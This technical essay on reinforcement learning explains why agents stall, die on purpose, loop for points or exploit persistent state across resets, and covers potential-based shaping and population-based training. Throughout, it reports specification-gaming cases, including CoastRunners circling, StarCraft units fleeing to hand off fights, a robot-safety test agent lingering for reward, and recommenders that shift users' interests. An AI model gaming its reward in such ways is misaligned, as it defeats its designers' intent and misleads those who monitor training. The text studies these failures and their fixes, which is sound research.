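An agent without a pause button can still stall by getting out of reach. Dharna and colleagues describe an early version of a hide-and-seek game in which Baker and colleagues trained teams of hiders and seekers. The playing area had no boundary and the hiders had a head start, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the endless running as rare, so not every team learned it.

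StarCraft agents found a way to leave the task to somebody else. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in, hand-written AI controls the enemy. In the simplest reward scheme, the agents get +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat.

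Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without intermediate rewards, the agents' rewards rose and the team thought training was going as planned. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the agents controlled them. The built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently.

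In a battle between equal armies, agents that have barely learned to fight can gain by leaving. If they stay, they lose almost every time, for an expected reward near −1. If they leave and the program that takes over is about as good as the one controlling the enemy, it wins about half the time, for an expected reward near 0. Agents that could win more than half their battles would do better to stay, but agents that always leave get little practice at fighting.

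The designers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. Samvelyan and colleagues also describe a similar change inside the battle area. In the normal game, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked. They disabled this for the agents' units to encourage the agents to discover tactics themselves. Otherwise, an agent could have earned some of its reward by standing still.

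Their benchmark also counts reaching the time limit as a defeat, so a losing team can't avoid defeat by stalling. Discounting still gives the team a smaller reason to delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in their experiments, a defeat at step 50 lowers the discounted return by about 0.61, and a defeat at step 150 lowers it by about 0.22. But delaying doesn't improve the win rate, which researchers use to score the benchmark.

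### Lingering near a collision

Agents can also leave a task unfinished because approaching the goal earns reward at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in the collision avoidance of a mobile factory robot. The learning agent was a simulated worker that chose its walking speed and turning rate and tried to get the robot to hit it. The robot's controller predicted the worker's movements. In two of the three set-ups, the robot also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when someone came too close.

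The reward at each step was a measure of risk:

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 100\left(1 + \dfrac{v_H v_R}{v_{\max,H}\, v_{\max,R}}\right) & \text{in a collision} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if the robot is moving without contact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, each divided by its maximum, and $d$ is the distance between them. A collision was worth 100 to 200, and a near miss at most 1 per step. A run ended when the robot reached its destination, when a collision revealed a safety flaw, or after 30 seconds of simulated time.

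The worker often learned to walk in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, then step away so that the robot would start again, and to repeat this until time ran out. At a distance of one metre, the worker earns about 0.37 points for each step in which the robot is moving, so it needs 272 such steps to match a collision worth 100. That many steps fit into thirty seconds only if the simulation takes more than nine steps per second. Even if a collision was worth more, it was uncertain, because the robot was built to avoid one. With a 10% chance of success, trying for a 100-point collision is worth 10 points on average, which is less than the worker earns from 28 steps at one metre from the moving robot.

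In some cases the lingering stalled the experiments. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the run if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for a long time without a collision. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A worker can presumably avoid the rule by repeatedly stepping out of the zone.

Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk score from the entire run. Repeated near misses now earned no more than the closest one alone, and the researchers found no further cases of the exploit. The new version found more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the accumulated reward. Average computing time fell by between 18.6% and 60.8%, with the largest drop from about 50 hours to under 20.

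Stopping the scanner trick does not explain all of that saving, because computing time also fell by 18.6% to 29.2% in the set-ups without a scanner, where the worker could not trigger emergency stops. Under the old reward, the worker could still have collected reward there by staying near the moving robot, or the new reward may have led it to collide sooner.

Rewarding an agent only for the highest risk it reaches in a run suits a search for a single dangerous event. Rewarding only the maximum would be wrong for a delivery robot, because ten deliveries should count for more than one. It also makes the final reward depend on the earlier part of the run, so an agent that can't observe the highest risk so far can't predict its reward. Huck and colleagues tested only one robot controller and don't claim that the result holds generally.

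### When is waiting legitimate?

Waiting is sometimes what the task requires. Pardo and colleagues trained agents that correctly stood still when they had too little time to reach a goal. In one of the StarCraft battles, three long-range units face five enemies that are strong against them. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the units can win only by retreating around the map and killing their pursuers one by one. This takes at least 100 steps, which is most of the battle. A rule that ended the episode whenever the agents ran away would prevent them from using this strategy.

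An agent can also pause without any time passing in the task. In the research environment introduced by *StarCraft II* (2017), the game waits at each step while the agent computes its next action. No game time passes during the wait, so a long delay neither postpones a defeat nor changes the discounting. The paper presents this as a simplification and play under strict time limits as the real challenge.

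Murphy's program used the pause button both to stall and to leave a game unfinished. In Bubble Bobble, where the player traps monsters in bubbles, it paused for about a thousand frames (17 seconds) on its last life. The search continued during the pause until it found a promising sequence of button presses. The program then resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, it paused and never resumed. Murphy was reluctant to forbid the button and suggested letting the program skip a turn during the search instead.

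The same action can be useful or evasive, so a rule about pausing has to depend on something else the environment can measure. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends ending a game after five minutes without any reward, instead of limiting its total length. Skilled agents can then play for as long as they keep scoring. The rule also ends games that freeze because of emulator bugs. A bug in BattleZone, for example, could leave the game in a state that neither ended nor gave any reward in more than 20 hours of random play.

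This kind of limit works when rewards arrive regularly. It would wrongly end a long task that gives a reward only on completion, and an agent can evade it by collecting a small reward now and then. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent in Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over, raising its score without progressing through the game.

Designers can instead end the episode when the agent moves too slowly. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) trained a car in a racing simulator and ended the episode if its speed dropped to about 5 km/h. The rule applied only after about the first 100 steps, so the car had time to accelerate. This rule suits a racetrack, where a car has no reason to stop, but in a city it would end the episode at every red light.

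The reward an agent gets for stalling matters as much as detecting the stall. The racing simulator gave a large negative reward for leaving the track. If stalling carried no penalty, a car about to leave the track would get a higher reward by braking until the episode ended.

In the example task, a detector that ends a pause at step 20 with a final reward of zero raises the value of pausing from −10 to −2. Pausing is then better than making an attempt, which has a value of −3. Scoring the detected stall as a failure lowers its value to −22, but an agent with a good reason to wait for 20 steps would receive the same penalty.

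## Why would an agent die on purpose or farm what comes back?

If a game continues after the player dies, as in Road Runner, death is a move within the episode. It takes the player to a respawn point and usually costs a life. Suppose that dying takes $k$ steps, that playing on from the current state is worth $V(s)$, that the respawn point is worth $V(b)$ to a player who still has every life, and that the lost life is worth $c$. If there are no rewards on the way, the agent gains by dying when

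$$\gamma^k\left(V(b) - c\right) > V(s)$$

For example, a bonus of 100 might be 60 steps away on foot but only 5 steps from the respawn point. At $\gamma = 0.99$, walking there is worth about 55.3. Dying takes one step, so the agent reaches the bonus in six steps in total, which is worth about 95.1. Dying is therefore better unless a life is worth more than about 40. Without discounting, both routes are worth 100, and the agent would walk if a life had any value.

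On the last life there is no respawn point, so the left side of the inequality becomes zero, and an agent with anything left to gain stops dying on purpose.

### Dying to travel

Murphy's program, which searches for button presses that raise numbers in a game's memory, wasted its early lives in Bubble Bobble. Murphy calls this a common theme in games with quick respawns, because death looks like "a fast way of warping to the corner". The program looked only a few seconds ahead, so it could not detect any harm from losing one of several lives. It avoided dying on its last life, when death would end the game.

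In Super Mario Bros., the program finished World 1-2 cleanly and then jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believes this was the best option it had found. The fall set Mario back by only one screen, and the program's objective didn't include the number of lives. The other button sequences were probably making little progress through a level that needs many precise jumps. If so, the search was partly the cause, and Murphy suggested making the program go back further and try more alternatives when it has few good options.

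Pac-Man died for a different reason. The program ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left, when the remaining dots were too far away for any candidate sequence to reach. At that point, dying was no better or worse than staying alive under its objective.

An agent can benefit from a restart even if nobody dies. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a football agent that had to score against a lone goalkeeper but kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the agent a clear shot. Suppose a direct shot succeeds with probability 0.3 and a shot after the throw-in with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, kicking the ball out is better if the restart delays the shot by fewer than about 109 steps. Ending the episode with no reward when the ball leaves play would remove the incentive.

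### Should losing a life end a training episode?

Many Atari games give the player several lives. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, ends an episode when the game is over. Agents trained this way often struggle to learn the significance of losing a life, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Mnih and colleagues therefore ended training episodes at each lost life in their 2015 work on DQN, but their test episodes still covered the whole game.

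Discounting helps explain the difficulty. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a spare life that will begin 1,000 steps from now and earn 50 points is worth about 0.002 today, so the agent has almost no reason to protect it.

Suppose an agent has one spare life. It can die at once, or play on for 200 steps, earning 0.1 points per step, and then die. Either way, it respawns beside a bonus worth 50 points, collects it, and the game ends.

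| How the points count | Die at once | Play on |
|---|---|---|
| Final game score | 50 | 70 |
| Training episode ends at game over, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 49.5 | 15.4 |
| Training episode ends at a lost life, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0 | 8.7 |

The agent trained until game over learns to die, because dying makes the bonus arrive sooner. The agent whose training episodes end when it loses a life scores higher, but only because it ignores the bonus. If the game stopped after 200 steps in total, dying at once would score 50 and playing on would score 20, but the agent trained on single lives would still play on.

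The experimental results are also mixed. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a Google library for reinforcement learning research, compares ending training episodes at a lost life with ending them at game over, using five runs of each. Ending at a lost life improved performance in some of the simpler games, but it can hinder performance in others because the agent cannot learn what happens after a death. The choice sometimes changed the reported scores dramatically, though less for DQN than for its successors. The published versions of DQN and three successors ended training episodes at a lost life, whereas Dopamine ends them at game over by default, so readers can't safely compare the published scores with Dopamine's.

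*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends using only the game-over signal, partly because the benchmark should give agents as little game-specific information as possible. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends the same. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) adds that an agent whose game ends at the first lost life may learn to survive instead of accumulating rewards.

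The concern about game-specific information matters for a benchmark of general learning ability. A designer training an agent for one game can use any information about it, and could also penalize each lost life while letting the episode continue. The agent would then still learn where it respawns and what rewards it can get there.

### When the learner treats a reset as a respawn

Training code can make the opposite mistake and give the agent credit for the next episode. If it uses the ordinary $\gamma$ on the transition to the next start, where White's method uses zero, the learner's target for an ending with reward $r$ becomes

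$$y = r + \gamma V(\text{start})$$

Value has then leaked across the reset. The learner adds $\gamma V(\text{start})$ to every ending, including failures. The leak also inflates $V(\text{start})$ itself. If a typical episode lasts $n$ steps and has a return of $G$, the estimate settles where

$$V(\text{start}) = G + \gamma^n V(\text{start}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(\text{start}) = \frac{G}{1-\gamma^n}$$

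In a task where the agent reaches a goal on the tenth step and earns a reward of 10, the correct value of the starting state at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 9.1, but the leak raises it to about 95.5.

Now suppose the agent has wandered off and is 200 steps from the goal. It can walk there, or fail at once with a penalty of 20:

| Learner | Walk to the goal | Fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.4 | −20 |
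| With the leak | 14.2 | 74.6 |

The learner with the leak chooses to fail, and only a penalty above about 80 would deter it. Its calculation would be correct if failure sent the agent back to the start within the same episode. But here the return stops accumulating at the failure, so the choice is a learning error.

When a task's only reward is a penalty for each step, the leak removes the incentive to finish. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner computes returns as if the −1s continued forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy appears to be worth −100, so a direct route to the exit looks no better than wandering forever.

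A designer can check for the leak with a one-step task that always gives a reward of 1. The learned value should settle at 1. If value leaks across the reset, the learned value climbs towards $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Loops that outscore finishing

An agent doesn't have to die to benefit from something that comes back. If a loop pays $g$ on every $m$th step, following it forever is worth

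$$V_{\text{loop}} = \gamma^{m-1}g + \gamma^{2m-1}g + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{m-1}g}{1-\gamma^m}$$

With a payment of 3 every 20 steps, the loop is worth about 13.6 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the agent could reach the finish in 100 steps, it would leave the loop only for a finishing reward above about 37. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward would have to exceed about 164, because a more far-sighted agent gives future laps more weight.

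The agent faces the same choice before each lap, so if one lap is worth delaying the finish, the next is too, and the agent never finishes. A time limit changes this if the agent can observe how much time is left. Without discounting, its best plan is then to loop until it has just enough time to collect the finishing reward. A larger finishing reward will then get the agent to finish, but won't stop it from looping first.

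The circling boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was playing CoastRunners, a racing game that rewards players for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

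According to OpenAI, circling also scored more than any boat could by completing the course normally. Better training on the same score therefore wouldn't have made the agent finish the race. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish. That would help only if the learned reward didn't create a new loop. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example, the learned reward did create a loop, because stepping back earned more than following the expert's route.

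*Specification Gaming Examples* includes several other loops:

- In the Atari game Q\*bert, an agent lured an enemy into following it off a cliff. This earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the trick forever.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent used a bug to stay in the treasure room and collect unlimited points instead of moving to the next level.
- In a pinball game, an agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

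The Q\*bert loop works because the agent earns enough points to replace the life it loses. If each fall uses one life and earns $e$ new lives on average, then $L$ lives last for about $L/(1-e)$ falls. Four lives last for 20 falls at $e = 0.8$. At $e = 1$ they never run out, so a rule that ends the episode when the agent has no lives left can't stop the loop.

The 2021 Atari review recommends ending every game after 30 minutes, partly because an agent can circle forever in the game Kangaroo. If a loop gives a reward of $g$ every $m$ steps, a limit of $T$ steps caps its total undiscounted reward at about $gT/m$. Looping is still the best choice if finishing earns less than that.

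The same problem can arise from a reward for doing damage. Some units in StarCraft II have shields that grow back when the unit is not under attack. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and the agent earns 1 for each point of damage. Killing the enemy in one attack earns 150. An agent that destroys the shield and retreats until the shield grows back earns 50 each time, so after three rounds it has earned as much and can still kill the enemy. If the agent also lost 1 for each point of shield that grew back, these rounds would earn nothing overall.

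### The agent that kept re-entering the goal area

A navigation agent found a loop that exploited a reward meant to guide it to the goal. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to search a simulated building for the place shown in a photograph. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, or end the episode by declaring that it had arrived. Otherwise, the episode ended after 1,000 steps.

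They first used a reward from earlier work by Al-Halah and colleagues. The agent received 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal and another 5 if it was also facing within 25 degrees of it. It lost 0.01 per step. Another term rewarded every reduction in distance to the goal and penalised every increase. A final term did the same for the angle to the goal, in radians, but only within one metre of the goal.

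That restriction created the loophole. The agent could enter the radius, earn reward by turning towards the goal, leave, turn back outside with no penalty for the turn, and repeat. A quarter turn towards the goal earns about 1.57. If a lap contains one such turn and takes ten steps, it earns about 1.47 after step penalties. Seven laps would then earn more than the 10 points for stopping correctly, and an episode has room for about a hundred laps.

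The agent learned to do this after about 300 million training steps. Its training reward rose sharply, but its success rate and route efficiency plunged. Anyone watching only the training reward would have thought the agent was improving.

Yadav and colleagues closed the loophole by defining the angle outside the radius as well. They set it to $\pi$ there, the worst possible value, and rewarded the agent at every step for the reduction in

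$$\hat\theta_t = \begin{cases} \theta_t & \text{inside the radius} \\ \pi & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

An agent that enters and turns to face the goal gains $\pi$ in total. If it leaves, it loses $\pi$.

The success rate was 82.0% with the new reward and 76.5% with the old one. Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the test with the highest success rate, so the old reward looks better here than it did by the end of training. On a weaker agent, the new reward made the routes more efficient but barely changed the success rate, which went from 60.6% to 59.9%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because it appears only in large enough experiments.

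### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The corrected reward is close to potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, uses a bicycle that has to move right along a row of positions to a goal worth 100. Every other move costs 1, and there is no discounting. A designer might add 3 for each move to the right to speed up learning:

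| Reward | Move right | Move left | Right and back again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With 3 added for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| With a potential that rises by 3 per position | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains a net reward of 1 for every trip back and forth, so it can eventually collect more than 100 without reaching the goal. The potential subtracts 3 for every move left, so each trip again loses as much reward as it did without the bonus.

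This happened in a more realistic bicycle simulation that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Specification Gaming Examples* places these circles around the goal, but the passage that Klassen quotes from the original paper places them around the starting point. The difference matters a little because an agent circling the start had made no lasting progress.

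The proof that a potential leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

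$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the same equation for a task with reward $R + F$, and its solution is $Q^* - \Phi(s)$. The shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action does not change.

Discounting makes the cancellation less obvious. A lap of $m$ steps that starts and ends in $s$ earns bonuses worth $-(1-\gamma^m)\Phi(s)$, which isn't zero. But the lap also postpones all the later bonuses, which are together worth $-\Phi(s)$ if the task never ends. The total is

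$$-(1-\gamma^m)\Phi(s) - \gamma^m\Phi(s) = -\Phi(s)$$

This is exactly what the agent would have received without the lap.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping bonuses learns in the same way as one that receives none but starts with the potentials in its table of values. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and later experience can correct it.

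According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), the potential-based form is also necessary for the guarantee. Any other bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but it can't be relied on to be safe in every task. For example, Yadav and colleagues' correction leaves out the factor $\gamma$, so it satisfies the theorem exactly only without discounting. The total bonus around every closed loop is still zero before discounting, which was enough to stop the exploit in their experiments.

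### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The guarantee needs one more condition in tasks that end, because the last potential remains in the sum, as it did with Event2Reward's progress bonus. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the return over an episode of $N$ steps as

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, but it can often choose where the episode ends. The potential of the final state, $\Phi(s_N)$, can therefore change which policy is best.

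Grześ gives an example with two endings, each one step away from a state with zero potential. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the return is $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 990 and 109.9. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the returns to 0 and 100.

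*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last potential has to be zero because no later step subtracts it.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping bonus on the final step. That fails because the agent keeps the potential of the last state before the ending. If each of two endings can be reached from only one state, and those states have potentials of 1,000 and 10, the agent can still pick the wrong ending. Setting the final potential to zero makes the last bonus $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels the potential the agent would otherwise keep.

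The rule also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in an endless task but not in one that can end. Suppose every ordinary state has a potential of 100. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each move between ordinary states then earns an extra $0.99 \times 100 - 100 = -1$, which is a step penalty. The ending has zero potential, so the last move earns an extra −100 instead. The discounted total of these extra rewards is −100 whether the episode lasts one step or a thousand, so the agent gains nothing from them by quitting early. If the designer applies the −1 penalty to the last move too, the agent can gain by quitting early.

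Grześ sets the potential to zero in any state where a recorded run stops, even if it stopped only because time ran out. The same state can keep its normal potential in other runs. This is correct when the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. If the learner bootstraps there, the state must keep its normal potential, because the estimated value of that state already has the potential subtracted. With a potential of 50 and $\gamma = 0.99$, setting it to zero would make the target 49.5 too low. Code that uses shaping therefore needs to distinguish terminations from truncations too.

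The requirement that terminal states have zero potential is easy to overlook when a program supplies the potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learned potential may not be zero at the end of an episode, so the designer has to set it to zero explicitly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images and keeps revising them during training. The guarantee holds despite those revisions, and even if the model's estimates of progress are wrong, provided that terminal states have zero potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same rule to exploration bonuses, setting the potential to zero only on the last step of each episode.

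Requiring the final potential to be zero can also remove some of the help that shaping was meant to provide. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only at the goal. With a final potential of zero, every failed episode from the same start has the same return. An agent that came within a metre of the goal gets the same return as one that went the wrong way, so a learner that compares only whole episodes can't tell which attempt was more promising.

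The paper therefore lets terminal states keep their potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. An agent trained this way can gain by ending an episode in a state with high potential. The designer must then ensure that no such ending is worth more than reaching the goal, including one that is close to the goal and can be reached sooner.

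## What happens when something survives the reset?

A reset is complete if the next episode starts from a fixed distribution of states that nothing in earlier episodes can change. Let $H_k$ be everything that happened up to the end of episode $k$, $S_0^{k+1}$ the first state of the next episode, and $\rho_0$ the fixed distribution. A complete reset satisfies

$$P(S_0^{k+1} = s \mid H_k) = \rho_0(s)$$

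for every state $s$ and every possible history. The state has to include everything that can affect later observations and rewards, even if the agent can't see it and the designer has forgotten it.

After an incomplete reset, whether the agent learns to exploit the persistent state depends on which rewards the training method counts.

### What resets tend to leave behind

The state of the random-number generator is usually harmless, since an agent would have to predict the numbers to benefit from it. Other leftovers matter more:

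- Programs can keep running after their files have gone. *BunshinRL* (2026), which presents a system for copying agents' workspaces, warns that copying the files alone misses the live state of browsers and other applications.
- Caches and working memory can hold old results. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory. According to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, agents could obtain them by reading beyond their own data.
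- Databases and accounts keep whatever an agent writes to them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives each user of a web application separate state, identified by a browser cookie, so that several agents can share the application. Tasks that only read a site don't need this protection, and *WEBSERV* (2025) leaves map and encyclopedia tasks out of its tests for that reason.
- External services lie outside the reset's reach. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training runs, restores the files and programs in an agent's sandbox but makes no guarantee about remote services that the agent can write to.
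- An agent may keep notes or a record of its earlier conversations.
- A robot stays where it stopped, and so does anything it dropped.

Some designers accept an incomplete reset because a complete one takes too long. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents to use phones. Restoring a phone's whole system takes several minutes, so the training loop only returns to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard may persist. Posts on social media can't be reverted from the phone. The paper treats training with these leftover changes as useful practice for real conditions, but the training loop still restores the phones fully from time to time, because accumulated changes could make the tasks trivial. For example, if the task is to switch on a setting, the agent may already have switched it on in an earlier episode.

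### An example with two actions

Suppose each episode lasts one step, in which the agent can take a reward of 1 or leave it. If it leaves the reward, it gets an extra 2 in the next episode. The agent can't see what it did in the previous episode.

| Previous episode | Take the reward now | Leave it now |
|---|---|---|
| Took the reward | 1 | 0 |
| Left the reward | 3 | 2 |

In both rows, taking the reward gives 1 more in the current episode than leaving it. A learner that gets credit only within the episode therefore always takes it and averages 1 per episode, while one that gets credit across episodes leaves it and averages 2. More generally, if the learner multiplies the next episode's reward by a weight $w$, leaving is better when $2w > 1$, but ordinary episodic training sets $w$ to zero.

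The learner that averages 1 maximises the return the designer specified, so it hasn't made a learning error. Whether the designer would prefer the other behaviour depends on what the extra 2 represents. If the agent earns it by leaving a shared workspace in good order, credit across episodes would help. If the agent earns it by changing its users to make them easier to please, the designer may want an agent that ignores the future benefit.

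Training can give credit across episodes in several ways. The designer may choose to add up rewards over multiple episodes, or a bug may leak value across the reset. A second process that tunes or selects learners by how well they perform over time can also have this effect.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this last possibility. They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist, and revealed when the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

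Their main test is the two-action example with every reward in the table reduced by 2 and then halved. They describe it as a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its past self, where leaving the reward is cooperation and taking it is defection. There are no formal episodes, but the discount factor is zero, so each step works like a one-step episode with an incomplete reset. The agent is meant to take the reward, and it fails the test if it mostly leaves it.

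Krueger and colleagues first used a standard learning algorithm, and its agents almost always passed. They then added population-based training, with the stated purpose of tuning the learning rate. This method runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every $T$ steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last of those steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts all the learners' settings. With this method added, agents in large populations often failed, especially when $T$ was small.

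The reward had not changed, and each learner still had a discount factor of zero. But the selection step copies a learner's policy along with its settings. In the example's units, a learner that habitually leaves the reward earns 2 at each step, while one that habitually takes it earns 1, so selection favours the first. A learner that switches from leaving to taking earns 3 once and then drops to 1. It may get copied after that step, but it soon falls behind the others.

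This can happen even when selection follows every step. Krueger and colleagues suggested two mechanisms and tested each separately. First, they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised the sum of the last $T$ rewards. Its agents passed up the reward only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if credit for later rewards was the cause.

The second mechanism needs no outer learner. Because an agent tends to repeat itself, when it leaves the reward it has usually left it on earlier steps too, and it receives 2. When it takes the reward, it has usually taken it earlier too, and it receives 1. A Q-learning agent that averages these experiences can estimate that leaving is at least as good, although taking would yield 1 more at any given step. This error occurred in 10 of 30 runs, where it produced the higher long-run total. It required a specially chosen starting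 state and one artificial memory, without which the agents always learned to take the reward.

Krueger and colleagues found similar effects in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction was zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other constant on the next step. This raised the expected squared error by about 0.25 on the current step, but reduced the total error over both steps if the other number's variance was greater than 0.25. Ordinary learners did not do this, but large populations under selection often did.

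### Swapping environments between learners

The remedy, called context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that passes up the reward then gives the extra 2 to whichever learner arrives next. Its score falls relative to the others, so the selection step no longer favours it. The method needs more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to the same copy before selection.

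Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still left the reward up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

Swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles and changed how likely that type of user was to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the opportunity. Swapping had no significant effect on the amount of change. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the simulation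 diverged, so a policy suited to one audience might not suit the next.

The simulation included these effects on users by design, so the result isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change their audiences. But it does show that a remedy that works when all copies of an environment stay alike can fail when they diverge.

### When memory across episodes is useful

Designers sometimes want early episodes to affect later ones. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent faces the same unfamiliar task for several episodes, which together make up a trial. It keeps its memory throughout the trial and learns from the total reward, so it can gain by using the first episode to explore.

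Suppose a familiar option always pays 1. A new option pays 3 in a quarter of all trials and nothing in the rest, and doesn't change during a trial. In a single episode, the new option is worth only 0.75, so the agent should choose the familiar one. In a trial of five episodes, it can try the new option once and then use whichever proved better. The expected total is

$$0.75 + 4\,(0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 1) = 6.75$$

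compared with 5 for always choosing the familiar option. An agent without memory couldn't use what it had found, and one with credit only for the current episode would have no reason to look. The agent still needs a complete reset between trials, or information from one task could affect its choices in the next.

Language-model agents face a similar situation when they do one task after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 20 personal-assistant tasks in a simulated phone environment and up to 40 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. The agents kept their conversation and files between tasks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as when each task started fresh, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

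What survived the reset sometimes helped later tasks and sometimes hurt them. One agent wrote a script to collect a user's contacts, but the script stopped after 130 records. It stayed on the disk, and later tasks used it with the same limit. Across the three models, agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs that used scripts with a fixed limit and 86.7% of runs that used scripts that checked for complete results. Froger and colleagues note that this comparison is observational, so harder tasks or weaker agents might explain part of the gap.

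They then trained a smaller model to work in long sessions. Each training example began with a record of about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) from earlier tasks and continued with six new ones. If $r_i$ is the reward for task $i$ on its own, the agent received

$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15 \times (\text{average reward on the later tasks})$$

for all but the last task, which counted only for itself. This gives credit across tasks, but not much. In the two-action example, leaving the reward on the fifth of six tasks would cost 0.85 and gain 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, and on earlier tasks the averaging would reduce the gain further. The agent would still take the reward.

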